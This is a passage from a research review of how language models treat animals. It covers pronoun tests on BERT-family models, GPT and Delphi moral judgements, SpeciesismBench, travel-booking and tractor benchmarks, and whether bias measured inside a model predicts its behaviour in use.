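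Rewording is still a concern with current models, though its effects can differ. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested two closed models for bias about places and found no sign that either was less biased only under the original wording. For one of them, GPT-6 Luna, rewording mainly changed how often it refused to answer. Reversing the rating scale raised its rate of refusing to rate the intelligence of people at given coordinates from 10% to 61%.

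A more general doubt is whether the probabilities a model assigns to words in a blank predict harm in real use. Felkner, Lim and May (2025), in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, compared such measures with tests of whether a model classifies one sentence as following from another, and found that the two barely correlated. They concluded that neither was better in all cases and recommended using both, along with tests of what a model does in practice.

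Takeshita and colleagues knew that templates limit what a test can find, so they also took sentences about animals from published books, hid the word "who", "which" or "that", and had the models guess it.

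## "Who" or "which": the pronoun test on sentences from books

Takeshita and colleagues took the sentences for this second experiment from Books3, about 100 gigabytes of text from published books. The hidden word was always "who", "whose", "whom", "which" or "that", referring to one of the 46 animal names. The test needs no artificial templates because a writer who uses a phrase like "the pig who lived next door" has already chosen to refer to the pig as someone. They chose Books3 because it is unlikely to overlap with BookCorpus, which is part of all four models' training text.

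A grammar program called CoreNLP identified the noun each pronoun refers to. A native speaker then checked ten sentences for each of the five pronouns and judged 47 of the 50 correct. One error involved "who" and two involved "whom". Ten sentences per pronoun is a small sample, and the check covered only sentences the program had found. Takeshita and colleagues acknowledge that CoreNLP may have missed more of the "who" sentences than of the others, in which case their counts understate how often English writers use "who" for animals.

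### How the score works

Human sentences are those whose author used "who", "whose" or "whom", and object sentences are those whose author used "that" or "which". For each sentence, the researchers took the model's highest probability for a pronoun of each kind:

p_human = max of p(who), p(whose), p(whom)

p_object = max of p(that), p(which)

The model makes an error when the wrong kind has the higher probability. An animal's score is the share of its human sentences that the model gets wrong, minus the share of its object sentences that the model gets wrong:

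score = (1/|H|) × Σ over H of 1[p_object > p_human] − (1/|O|) × Σ over O of 1[p_human > p_object]

H is the set of human sentences about the animal, O is the set of object sentences, and |H| and |O| are their sizes. The term 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. These numbers are invented:

| Name | Human sentences | Wrongly "that" or "which" | Object sentences | Wrongly "who", "whose" or "whom" | Score |
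|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pig | 200 | 60 (0.30) | 800 | 80 (0.10) | 0.20 |
| dog | 500 | 150 (0.30) | 500 | 200 (0.40) | −0.10 |

The model changes "who" to "which" or "that" equally often for pigs and dogs, but it makes the reverse error more often for dogs. The score therefore classes the pig as an object and the dog as a person. A score of 0 means only that the two error rates are equal. A perfect model would score 0, and a model that chose by coin toss would score about 0.

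Using the highest probability instead of the sum slightly favours the human pronouns. "That" and "which" often fit the same sentence, so a model might give each of them a probability of 0.3 and give "who" 0.35. The test would count this as "who", even though the object pronouns total 0.6.

### How often each pronoun appears

These are the counts for the 45 names other than "human":

| Corpus | that | which | who | whose | whom | Share of "that" and "which" |
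|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 103,361 | 28,231 | 39,593 | 4,012 | 1,690 | 74% |
| BookCorpus | 4,949 | 1,419 | 2,988 | 171 | 50 | 66% |
| Wikipedia | 9,265 | 6,586 | 6,648 | 396 | 274 | 68% |

Takeshita and colleagues conclude that English text tends to treat animals as objects. That conclusion depends on counting "that" as an object pronoun, but English speakers also use "that" for people, as in Dillon and Pang's example of students "that study hard" (*Deer who are distant*, 2017). If "that" is excluded, the human pronouns outnumber "which" in all three corpora, by 45,295 to 28,231 in Books3.

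Writers use "that" more for animals than for humans. In Books3, it makes up 58% of the pronouns for the 45 nonhuman animal names and only 13% of those for "human". It is weaker evidence than "which" that an author sees an animal as a thing, but both count equally in the score.

"Whose" has the opposite problem, because it is also the normal word for things, as in "a house whose roof leaks". No other pronoun on the list fits in "the chicken whose feathers fell out", so a model should nearly always predict "whose" there, whatever it has learned about chickens.

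### Dogs as objects, pigs less so

All four models had negative scores for "human" and positive scores for "chicken" and "turkey", as the researchers expected. They did not expect BERT and RoBERTa to have positive scores for "dog" and "cat". The paper shows the scores only in charts, which arrange the names in order, so this table uses ranks, where 1 is the most person-like of the 46 names and 46 is the most object-like.

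| Name | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| pig | 16 | 17 | 25 | 16 |
| sheep | 20 | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| cat | 26 | 37 | 11 | 2 |
| dog | 33 | 35 | 12 | 8 |
| cow | 35 | 34 | 16 | 23 |
| turkey | 37 | 31 | 38 | 42 |
| chicken | 38 | 40 | 42 | 39 |
| horse | 41 | 38 | 26 | 26 |
| fly | 45 | 45 | 44 | 46 |
| deer | 46 | 46 | 33 | 36 |

In BERT, pigs and sheep rank as less object-like than cats and dogs, and in RoBERTa, so do turkeys and cows. "Deer" and "fly" are at the object-like end in both models, though neither is a typical farmed animal. A simple division between farmed and companion animals therefore doesn't fit these two models, although they had grouped the farmed animals most neatly in the template results. The division fits the two smaller models better. Cats and dogs rank as less object-like than pigs and cows in both, but in DistilBERT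 sheep rank as less object-like than either pet.

Later chat models do make such a division, as Jotautaitė and colleagues found, so pronouns are probably just a poor guide to it.

Takeshita and colleagues suggest that the models treated "dog" and "cat" as objects because they are general names, which often don't refer to a particular individual. As evidence, they report that the breed names "newfoundland" and "persian" had negative (person-like) scores in all four models. But a Persian in a book is much more likely to be a person from Persia than a cat. "Molly" and "robin", which also rank as person-like in BERT and RoBERTa, are first names. In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, two of the three researchers later dropped "newfoundland", "persian", "robin" and two other names from the list because they considered them unlikely to mean animals. Dropping these names removes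 most of the support for their explanation.

The idea is still plausible. "Bird" and "fish" are even more general than "dog", and both are towards the object end in all four models. But the idea can't explain why pigs are less object-like than dogs, because "pig" is just as general as "dog". Breed names without a common second meaning, such as "collie" and "spaniel", would be a fairer test.

### A model that knows only the odds

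A positive score doesn't show that a model is more biased against an animal than its training text is. Suppose the rest of the sentence suggests the right pronoun 70% of the time. If authors use human and object pronouns equally often for an animal, a model is most accurate when it chooses the suggested pronoun. It then gets 30% of each kind of sentence wrong and scores 0.

Now suppose that authors use "that" or "which" for the animal three-quarters of the time. Following the hint is still right 70% of the time, but always choosing an object pronoun is right 75% of the time. A model that predicts as well as it can will therefore ignore the hint, get every human sentence wrong and every object sentence right, and score 1, the maximum. To do this, it only needs to have learned how often authors use each kind of pronoun for the animal.

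The researchers' results suggest that something like this happened. They correlated each name's score with the use of object pronouns for it in Wikipedia and BookCorpus. The correlation was 0.77 for BERT, 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.81 for DistilBERT and 0.74 for ALBERT. They attribute RoBERTa's lower correlation to the other text in its training corpus.

The paper correlates the scores with a measure it calls a "frequency" in the table and a "ratio" in the discussion, so it is unclear which one it used. The difference matters because a raw count would be high for any animal that people often write about. The measure is probably the ratio, because ranking the 46 names by their total number of pronouns in Wikipedia gives an order that barely matches the order of BERT's scores (a rank correlation of about 0.16).

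On that reading, the odds account for 30% to 66% of the variation in scores, depending on the model. "Human" and names like "persian" may inflate these figures, because they have low scores and appear mostly with human pronouns.

Word frequencies explain the results for dogs and cats less well. In Wikipedia and BookCorpus, human pronouns are about as common for them as object pronouns, so a model that had learned only those frequencies should have scored both animals near 0. Perhaps BERT and RoBERTa generalized from other animals, for which "that" and "which" are more common.

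### When English writers use "who" for an animal

In the early 1960s, the primatologist Jane Goodall submitted her first scientific paper, and the editor changed every "who" for a chimpanzee to "which". Goodall changed them back. *Elephants Who Marry Mice are Very Unusual* (Gilquin and Jacobs, 2006) recounts this story and compares the advice of 45 dictionaries, grammars, style guides and news organisations. Twenty accept "who" for animals in at least some cases. News organisations are the most permissive (9 of 13 accept it), but they usually require the animal to have a name or a known sex. The Associated Press, for example, uses "who" for "Susie the cat" but "which" for "the cat".

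This rule may be another reason why dogs and cats came out as objects. In "Rover, who was barking", the pronoun refers to "Rover", which isn't one of the 46 names, so the test leaves the sentence out. Dogs and cats have personal names far more often than pigs or deer do, so the experiment probably missed many of the sentences in which writers treat them most like people.

Gilquin and Jacobs also searched the British National Corpus, 100 million words of British English from the early 1990s, for 914 animal nouns followed closely by "who" or "whom". After removing false hits by hand, they had 738 sentences. "Dog" appeared in 114 of these, "horse" in 70, "cat" in 35, "sheep" in 10, and "cow" and "pig" in 7 each. They didn't count "which" or "that", so these figures partly reflect how much people write about each animal. In more than 60% of the sentences, the writer gave the animal a name or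 some other human-like characteristic. A single book can also distort the results, as 16 of the 18 sentences about eagles came from one novel.

Gupta (2006), in *Foxes, Hounds, and Horses*, compared "who" with "which" using Google searches for phrases like "cat who" and "cat which". The share of "who" was 96% for "man", 83% for "cat", 76% for "dog", 41% for both "horse" and "cow", and 25% for "chicken". These shares seem to separate pets from farmed animals much more clearly than BERT's ranking does, perhaps because Gupta left out "that". But horses are lower than Gupta expected, and they are also near the object end in BERT and RoBERTa. In the hunting reports Gupta studied, the horse simply carries out the rider's commands, and the writers treat it as hardly more personal than a motorbike.

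The searches also gave "tomato" a score of 62%, well above "horse", because of children's stories and chatroom slang for women. Gilquin and Jacobs had a similar problem with "sharks" that referred to landlords, and removed such cases by hand. Takeshita and colleagues report no such step, so some of their sentences about a pig "who" did something may describe a man whom a character in a novel dislikes, or a talking pig in a story. "Monkey", "fox", "wolf" and "rat", which people also use for each other, all rank as more person-like than "dog" in BERT. "Chicken" doesn't, although it is also an insult, so the use of these words as insults can't fully explain the ranking.

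Sentence structure also affects the choice of pronoun. According to a grammar book that Gilquin and Jacobs cite, "who" is more likely when the animal does something than when someone does something to it. A writer might refer to rhinoceroses "who live in the park" but to a rhinoceros "which we saw". This might explain why deer are at the extreme, since people in books often shoot them or see them from a distance. It probably affects farmed animals too. *Animals, animacy and anthropocentrism* examines about six million words from scientific journals, in which "were" directly follows an animal's name 8,416 times. In 6,047 of those cases, something is done to the animals, as in "were fed" or "were housed".

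"Who" is not a reliable sign of kindness either. Gilquin and Jacobs found a sentence about flies "who had to be slaughtered", and others about animals "who" underwent surgery in experiments. On websites about the British ban on foxhunting, Gupta found that supporters of hunting used "who" for foxes in 15 of 21 cases, opponents in 5 of 10 and neutral writers in none of 9. These samples are tiny, but they fit Gupta's explanation that hunters like to present the fox as a clever and worthy opponent. A model trained on these pages might learn to use "who" for foxes mostly from supporters of hunting.

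### The rest of the sentence

A language model's predictions also depend on what an animal or object does in a text. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023), in *When Language Models Fall in Love*, gave text generators short stories in which things behave like people. One is about a diamond who tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers, and it ends with "the diamond was quite", which can continue with "foolish" or "valuable". In more than 90% of the stories, the large models gave a higher probability to the word that suits a person, although without the story they gave a higher probability to words like "valuable".

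The surrounding text affects whether BERT predicts "who" or "which". If a pig in a novel complains about the weather, BERT may predict "who" because the pig is complaining, and this reveals little about the word "pig". The score for "pig" therefore depends partly on what pigs do in books. Researchers could isolate the effect of the word by replacing "dog" with "pig" in the same sentence and measuring how much the probability of "who" changes. Takeshita and colleagues compared different sentences for each animal, so they could not tell whether the animal's name or the surrounding text caused the difference in scores.

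Newer work has looked at "he", "she" and "it" instead. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, continue a story about a talking bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. In 23,800 stories, the models used "he" for the animal 40.6% of the time, "she" 2.2% of the time, and neutral pronouns, nearly always "it", 38.2% of the time. The rest of the time, they repeated the animal's name. They rarely used singular "they", though English writers sometimes use it for animals (Brown, *English pronouns and human exceptionalism*).

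Finkley and colleagues studied gender, but they remark that "it" may objectify a pig more than repeating "the pig" does. The models avoided "he" and "she" for a talking animal somewhat more often than people given nearly the same story did (57% of the time, compared with about 47%).

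## From GPT-3 to current chat models: do the associations reach generated text?

If word vectors and blank-filling tests reveal a lasting pattern in how models handle animals, that pattern should also appear when a model writes text or gives a moral verdict. In 2022, Hagendorff and colleagues looked for it by putting questions about animals to GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, and Delphi, a model that other researchers had trained on people's moral judgements. Both models are now outdated, but some problems with these tests recur in newer tests.

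### GPT-3 and Delphi in 2022

The researchers asked GPT-3 what twelve kinds of animal are "good for". Its answer for pigs was "pork, bacon, ham, sausages", for cows "milk, meat, leather, pulling", and for dogs "companionship, hunting, herding, protection". The answers were not always reliable. Those for tuna included "being a mammal" and "being a reptile".

The question invites such answers, because "good for" asks how people use an animal. The prompt also began with four finished examples, and GPT-3 tends to continue the pattern in its prompt. Elephants were good for "memorizing things, grief, altruism, work". Sheep, the only one of the four animals that Western farmers commonly keep for food, were good for "cuteness, wool, bleating, meat". The examples don't explain everything, since GPT-3's list for pigs had four kinds of meat and nothing like cuteness. But the researchers recorded only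 one answer per animal, with the randomness turned off, so other examples might have produced quite different lists.

They also gave GPT-3 sentences with no clue to the answer, such as "Two animals are playing in the meadow, a dog and a pig". Then they asked which animal should be confined, which is slaughtered and which looks ugly. Nine sentences gave 27 answers:

| Question | Farmed animal | Other animal | Both | "Unknown" |
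|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should be confined | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is slaughtered | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Looks ugly | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The instrumental association was more consistent than the pejorative one. GPT-3 called pigs ugly three times and a chicken once, but never a cow. The evidence is thin, because the nine sentences use only three pairs of animals (dog and pig, cat and chicken, camel and cow). The instrumental answers may also reflect fact rather than bias, since a pig is more likely than a dog to end up in a slaughterhouse.

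Delphi classed killing a cat or a dog as wrong and killing a pig, a cow or a chicken as okay. Its output was "It's okay" for killing a pig after a miserable life in a factory farm, but "It's cruel" for killing a pig on the street. A fixed link between "pig" and slaughter would not produce both answers, so Delphi had apparently learned when people find it normal to kill pigs. Since it learned this at least partly from labelled moral judgements, its 22 answers are better evidence about those labels than about ordinary English.

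### GPT-4 and the ETHICS sentences

In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka used a larger sample from ETHICS, a dataset in which people labelled short descriptions of actions as morally wrong or not. Of 21,795 items, 864 contained the name of an animal or a meat. One of the two researchers, who studies animal ethics, judged 163 of these to be speciesist. One was "I ate broccoli, chicken liver, fava beans, with a nice chianti". It looks like a reworked line from the fictional cannibal Hannibal Lecter, in which case the writer specified chicken to make the meal innocent.

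The researchers asked three models whether each action was morally wrong. They also tried a longer prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, instructing them to consider "anti-speciesism and veganism".

| Model and prompt | Wrong | Not wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 3.7% | 96.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.5% | 70.6% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5, anti-speciesist prompt | 12.3% | 82.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.6% | 61.3% | 38.0% |
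| GPT-4, anti-speciesist prompt | 62.0% | 23.3% | 14.7% |

These figures depend heavily on who chose the sentences. By the researcher's anti-speciesist standard, all 163 actions are wrong, but most people see nothing wrong with eating chicken liver. GPT-4's 61.3% therefore shows mainly that its answers often matched majority opinion. The test has no matching sentences about eating dogs, so it can't show that GPT-4 ranks animals by species. Delphi's 96.3% is even less informative, because Delphi may have repeated labels from ETHICS, which was in its training data.

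GPT-4 condemned one action with the shorter prompt and 101 with the longer one. Its parameters were the same both times, so any associations stored in them did not alone determine its judgments. However, the longer prompt may only have specified whose opinion GPT-4 should give. With the same change of prompt, GPT-3.5 called more of the actions acceptable.

### SpeciesismBench and the comparison with people

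Jotautaitė and colleagues ran much broader tests in 2025. For SpeciesismBench, they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write short first-person statements, such as "Pheasant hunting is my favorite sport", and three people checked the results. Of the 1,003 statements, 536 are about meat. Seventeen models then classified each statement as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or not. On average, the models labeled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% morally wrong.

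The 86% is weak evidence that models recognise speciesism, because the benchmark contains only statements that the researchers consider speciesist. A model that called every sentence about animals speciesist would score 100%. Adding a few hundred harmless statements, such as "I took my pig to the vet", would have shown whether the models can tell the difference.

The moral verdicts are more useful because they varied with how the animals were used. Models condemned 49% of the statements about fur, 38% of those about hunting, 30% of those about leather and 28% of those about meat, which is roughly how Western opinion ranks these practices. They condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits but 27% of those about sheep. The rabbit statements may more often be about fur or laboratories, which could explain some of that gap. The benchmark deliberately excludes cats and dogs, so it can't be used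 to compare farmed animals with companion animals. Newer models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models psychological tests that other researchers had given to Americans. In one, respondents choose which of two sinking boats to save, with up to 100 humans or animals on board. In another, they choose whether a human or a chimpanzee gets a life-saving medicine.

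| Test | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with speciesist opinions (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 1.8 to 3.3 |
| Saving humans over dogs (0 = no preference, 15 = always humans) | adults 9.9, children 0.2 | 13.4 to 15.0 |
| Saving humans over pigs (same scale) | adults 12.3, children 4.6 | 14.3 to 15.0 |
| Human or chimpanzee, both of high mental capacity (1 = human, 4 = either, 7 = chimpanzee) | 1.7 | 4.0 |

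The models look less speciesist than people on two tests and more speciesist on the other two. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models' answers depend on mental capacity rather than species. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacity, five of the seven models favored saving it. However, the prompt drew attention to capacity, and the tests were probably in the models' training data.

When one boat carried a dog and the other a pig, both adults and children favoured the dog, as the word vectors would predict, but the models showed hardly any preference. They may still treat dogs and pigs differently, since "can't decide" is an easy answer for a chat model. But the result shows that an association in English text doesn't always reappear when a model has to choose.

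The speciesist bias reappeared strongly when the models wrote freely. The researchers asked four of them to continue phrases such as "Killing a pig" or "Eating a dog". For pigs, cows and chickens, the models went along with the phrase 59.4% of the time on average. For cats, dogs and dolphins, they objected or refused 95% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the exception and objected to 71.1% of the prompts about farmed animals. The models also used euphemisms in 53.8% of the texts about farmed animals and 22.2% of the others. They rationalised violence in 19.4% of the texts about farmed animals and 0.6% of the others.

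The gap between the two groups of animals is too large to be due to chance, although each group has only nine phrases, and each model answered each phrase five times. The cause is less clear. American law forbids slaughtering dogs and cats for food and protects dolphins, so some refusals may come from training against helping with crimes. The euphemism figures are also hard to interpret, because a third of the phrases already contained the verb "processing", one of Dunayer's examples of industry language, and a model that refuses has less occasion to use euphemisms.

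The models showed much less sign of pejorative associations than of accepting the use of pigs. They also responded to 15 stereotypes, including "Farm animals are commodities" and "Animals don't have individual personalities". They objected to 60.3% and gave a balanced discussion of nearly all the rest. Only GPT-3.5 endorsed any, and it endorsed 5.3%.

### Travel bookings and tractors in 2026

More recent tests measure what models do when they act for someone. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book trips for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. Each of the 13 scenarios offered six to eight options, including at least one that exploits animals, such as a bullfight or an elephant ride. Choosing at random would avoid those options 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided them 64.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 only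 about 19%.

The researchers wrote the harmful option to fit the customer's request best, so an agent that considers only the request would choose it. A score below chance therefore doesn't establish that a model places little value on animals. When the prompt described the travel company as one that values animals, the models avoided harmful options more often, by 48 percentage points on average.

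The models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. An association with the word "dolphin" can't easily explain that difference. The share of searches, news and Wikipedia text about each activity that concerned animal welfare correlated with the models' choices at 0.58 (p = 0.039). The total amount of such text did not predict the choices significantly. With only 13 scenarios this is weak evidence, but it suggests that what people write about an activity may matter more than the animal's name.

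*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a corn-harvesting game. When an animal blocks the tractor, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses a little fuel. All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farmed ones, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. If the direction of the difference were random for each model, all nine would agree about four times in a thousand.

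This seems to reverse the 2025 result, in which farmed animals fared worse. But the earlier comparison used cats, dogs and dolphins, while the wild animals here include opossums, squirrels and boars. The prompt also sets the game on "your family's farm", which makes the pig look like property. The researchers suspect that models spared farmed animals partly because of their economic value. If so, associating a pig with its usefulness to people can protect it in one situation and justify killing it in another. Every model killed boars more often than pigs, although biologists usually classify the two as the same species.

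The wording of the prompt mattered far more than the kind of animal. When the prompt said that the team's morality would count towards its score, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals in its way. Without that line, it drove over all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over 4.5% with the line and 98.4% without it. With the line in place but step-by-step reasoning switched off, it drove over 94.3%. A word-association measure that gives each animal one score could not predict these changes.

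### Does bias inside a model predict bias in use?

Researchers have studied this question much more thoroughly for people than for animals. They call bias measured inside the model intrinsic and bias measured in a task extrinsic. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) trained word vectors and measured their bias with WEAT. They then made the vectors more or less biased, built language software on each version, and checked whether the software's errors became more or less lopsided.

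One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, as in "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", and another was to detect hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of trained systems, the researchers found no reliable correlation between WEAT and the errors. The correlation was moderately positive for pronouns with Word2Vec, but absent or even negative in most conditions. They advised against using WEAT to judge software, but accepted it as a way to study bias in human texts. The result has little bearing on the work of Leach and colleagues on everyday English, but it weakens the prediction by Hagendorff and colleagues that biased vectors lead to biased models.

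Part of the problem was that the tests being compared did not all cover the same topic. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) pointed out that one of the WEAT tests concerned school subjects while the pronoun task concerned occupations. When they took the word lists from each task's own data, they found moderate to high correlations with some measures of biased behaviour, but little or none with others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also found that the correlation depended on the data used. An intrinsic measure of gender bias correlated strongly with behaviour when both used the same dataset, but explained only 2.5% of the variation when it used a different one.

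The mismatch is usually worse for animals. Whether "pig" lies near "ugly" has little to do with whether a model will write a recipe for pork. BERT's use of "slaughtered" is closer to that behaviour, and the later results on killing and eating match it better than they match the vectors for "cute" and "ugly". But a model can reproduce the vocabulary of slaughter or animal welfare without its text favouring a side. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) makes this point about tests that measure how predictable a text is to a model. It instead uses a benchmark that pairs answers with mostly the same animal-welfare vocabulary but different conclusions.

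All of this early work studied software that classifies text. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noted that text generators might behave differently, and there is now evidence that they do. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often a model picks an occupation when the sentence contains "he" instead of "she", both in the model's plain continuation of a sentence and in its answer to a multiple-choice question. Across 40 occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models. The correlations were weaker for some other traits, falling to 0.42 for nationality.

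These correlations are so high partly because the two tasks use the same sentences and the same model. The study therefore supports predicting a chat model's answers from its own word probabilities, but not predicting GPT-4's answers from GloVe word vectors, which come from a separate program.

Sivakumar and colleagues also compared two models before and after instruction training, in which developers train a model on examples of requests and good responses. Average gender bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. The pattern of bias across occupations barely changed, with before-and-after correlations of 0.99 and 0.98.

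In newer models, a strong association doesn't always affect decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models by having them guess social status from Chilean surnames, then assess applicants who differed only in surname. On a 100-point scale for high status, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored upper-class surnames 62 points above common ones, but the surname made practically no difference to its decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the effect on decisions was only 0.20, though with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

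The same may not hold for pigs. The applicants came with relevant evidence of their merits, so the models didn't have to rely on surnames. The prompt "Killing a pig" contains only the animal and the act. Developers also train models not to discriminate against people, while bias research has mostly neglected animals.

No one yet seems to have compared an open model before and after instruction training to find the source of its speciesist bias. A researcher could give both versions the same sentences about killing, eating and keeping animals, changing only the animal's name. If the gap between dogs and pigs existed before instruction training, as the gender pattern did in Mistral and Falcon, the likely source would be the pretraining text. If it appeared only afterwards, the refusals that Jotautaitė and colleagues found for cats and dogs would probably come more from the developers' choice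 of training examples.

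## Do the models mirror speciesist language in their training text?

Even if the gap between dogs and pigs comes from the pretraining text, the text could produce it in very different ways. Hagendorff and colleagues assumed, without testing, that word vectors reflect society's speciesism. At least five explanations fit the 2022 results, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Prediction |
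|---|---|
| Writers use speciesist language | Euphemisms and object pronouns, especially for farmed animals |
| Writers report facts about farming | Words for killing and use that match what people do to each animal, even in text by opponents of farming |
| Animal names have double meanings | Food words for "chicken" and "turkey", but few for "pig" and "cow" |
| People insult each other with animal names | Negative words for "pig", "rat" and "snake", but also for "dog" |
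| The model adds something | Different associations in models trained on the same text |

More than one of these can be true of a single sentence. For example, "Around 1.3 billion pigs are slaughtered annually for meat worldwide" states a fact about farming and also leaves out the people who slaughter the pigs.

### Words for killing

The direct evidence about speciesist language comes from linguists who study how people write about killing. Jepson (2008), in *A Linguistic Analysis of Discourse on the Killing of Nonhuman Animals*, collected 1,587 examples of words for killing from North American English. The terms for killing humans were specific. "Execute", for example, implies that a state did the killing, and "murder" doesn't cover killing an enemy soldier in battle. "Euthanize", "destroy" and "put to sleep" were much vaguer when the victim was an animal. Writers used "euthanize" for a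 sick cat, a pit bull that had attacked a girl, surplus piglets and 129 cattle that might have been exposed to mad cow disease. In 200 of the 336 examples about euthanizing animals, "humane" or "humanely" came before the term.

The basic meaning of "slaughter", by contrast, is killing animals for their bodies. Jepson found that the word conveyed almost no emotion or moral judgement when the victims were animals, but implied exceptional brutality when they were people. The rare emotional uses about animals concerned victims like baby seals, never typical farmed animals.

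Jepson's findings complicate the best result from BERT, its link between farmed animals and "slaughtered". Dunayer argues that industry words hide cruelty, but Jepson found that "slaughter" hides nothing about the act. If the word is evidence of speciesism, it is because writers use it so calmly, which Jepson attributes to most people taking it for granted that animals are killed for meat. A researcher could test for that calm directly by giving BERT "The slaughter of the chickens was ___" and "The slaughter of the villagers was ___", and comparing how often it predicts words like "brutal". Facts about farming would not explain a large difference, so this would be better evidence of a speciesist pattern than the word "slaughtered" on its own.

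Jepson's sample was not random. Franklin (2025), in *Whodunit?*, calls the method vague and unsystematic and says nobody could validate or replicate it. That objection is fair for the count of "humane", but less fair for the point about "slaughter", which anyone can check against a few newspapers.

Franklin's own work is more systematic. It uses "People, Products, Pests and Pets", a collection of about nine million words of text about animals that includes journal articles, news, laws, campaign leaflets and interviews. Franklin hand-labelled 1,682 examples of 14 verbs that can refer to killing. A second person labelled 100 of them, with agreement of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Humans performed the action in 83% of the examples. In 77% of those, the text identified them only five or more clauses away from the verb, or not at all.

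Some of this pattern reflects scientific style rather than a general tendency in English to leave out who kills animals. Journal articles make up two-thirds of the collection, and scientists routinely leave themselves out of their sentences, whether they are killing mice or heating a solution. Without the journal articles, the share fell from 77% to 65%, still a majority, so style does not explain the whole pattern.

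A harder problem is that none of the four masked models was trained on this collection. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, which probably contain less about animals killed in laboratories and more fiction about talking animals. The industry texts studied in *Language, Power and the Social Construction of Animals* are even less typical of the training text. These studies show speciesist patterns in English, but not how often those patterns appeared in the models' training text. Takeshita and colleagues compared text and models directly only for pronouns, where the two correlated fairly well.

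The killing verbs also reveal two weaknesses in the fill-in-the-blank test. One is that RoBERTa may have carried over words from sentences about plants. It linked "harvested" to chickens, pigs and sheep, but even in Franklin's collection about animals, only 49% of the uses of "harvest" referred to killing. The share must be far lower in ordinary English, because people mostly harvest crops. RoBERTa's list for "pig" also includes "dried" and "peeled". Calling the result speciesist is still reasonable, since the model describes a pig like a vegetable, but it may not have learned this from text that described pigs that way.

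The other weakness is that the test excludes common phrases for killing pets. In *Acts of Killing, Acts of Meaning*, an earlier thesis based on the same examples, Franklin (2020) found that writers typically use "put down" and "put to sleep" for pets. BERT can fill the blank with only one token, so it could not have produced "put to sleep" for a dog. Some of the contrast between slaughtered chickens and unslaughtered dogs therefore comes from the test's design, although people do kill far more chickens than dogs.

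### Facts about farming

If the models had learned only facts, they should associate words for killing with the animals that people kill. BERT's results fit this loosely, since people eat all six animals that have "slaughtered" among their top five words.

The models' words fit the numbers of animals killed much less well. People kill far more fish than chickens, but the words Takeshita and colleagues list for "fish" include none about killing. BERT's top five are "endemic", "predatory", "widespread", "perennial" and "barred", and RoBERTa's include "freshwater" and "reef". People also slaughter many more ducks than cows, yet "slaughtered" is in BERT's top five for "cow" but not for "duck", where it may have just missed the list. For fish, the likely reason is that writers say "caught" instead of "slaughtered", and that many Wikipedia articles about fish describe where a species lives. The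 models seem to have learned what people write about each animal, which only roughly matches the facts.

The names of dogs and horses, like those of pigs and other farmed animals, appear near words about how people use them. Jepson summarises the linguist Goatley's study of BBC World Service radio, in which common neighbours of "horse" included "racing", those of "dog" included "trained" and "watch", and those of "mice" included "diabetic", "gene" and "liver". The most common neighbour of "bird" was "killed". These instrumental associations differ because people use the animals differently, so a test limited to words about slaughter will find them mainly for farmed animals.

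Training data can also misrepresent the facts. Hagendorff and colleagues found that popular image collections mostly show cows, pigs and chickens outdoors, although the overwhelming majority live in crowded factory farms. They tested five image classifiers on 400 new pictures of hens and pigs. Four did much worse on the factory farm pictures than on the free-range ones, with differences in accuracy of 21% to 46%. Mirroring their data well may have made these classifiers worse at recognising farmed animals in the conditions where most of them live.

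Text could have the same fault. If BERT had been trained only on picture books, it might link cows with meadows and not with slaughter. The real BERT does link cows with slaughter, which is closer to the truth, so it is odd to call that link a distortion. Hagendorff and colleagues reply, in effect, that being true isn't enough. They want language models to show the world as it should be, but they want image classifiers to show it as it is, because idyllic photographs help to hide the injustice. This is a coherent moral position, but it means that their word "bias" covers both accurate and inaccurate models, so we can't infer anything about the cause of a bias in this sense just from finding it.

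For pejorative associations, double meanings and insults are more serious rivals than farming facts.

### "Chicken" the bird and "chicken" the meat

English has separate words for the meat of pigs and cows, "pork" and "beef", but not for the meat of chickens, turkeys and ducks. In GloVe and Word2Vec, recipes therefore affect the vector for "chicken" far more directly than the vector for "pig". BERT could in principle distinguish the animal from the meat.

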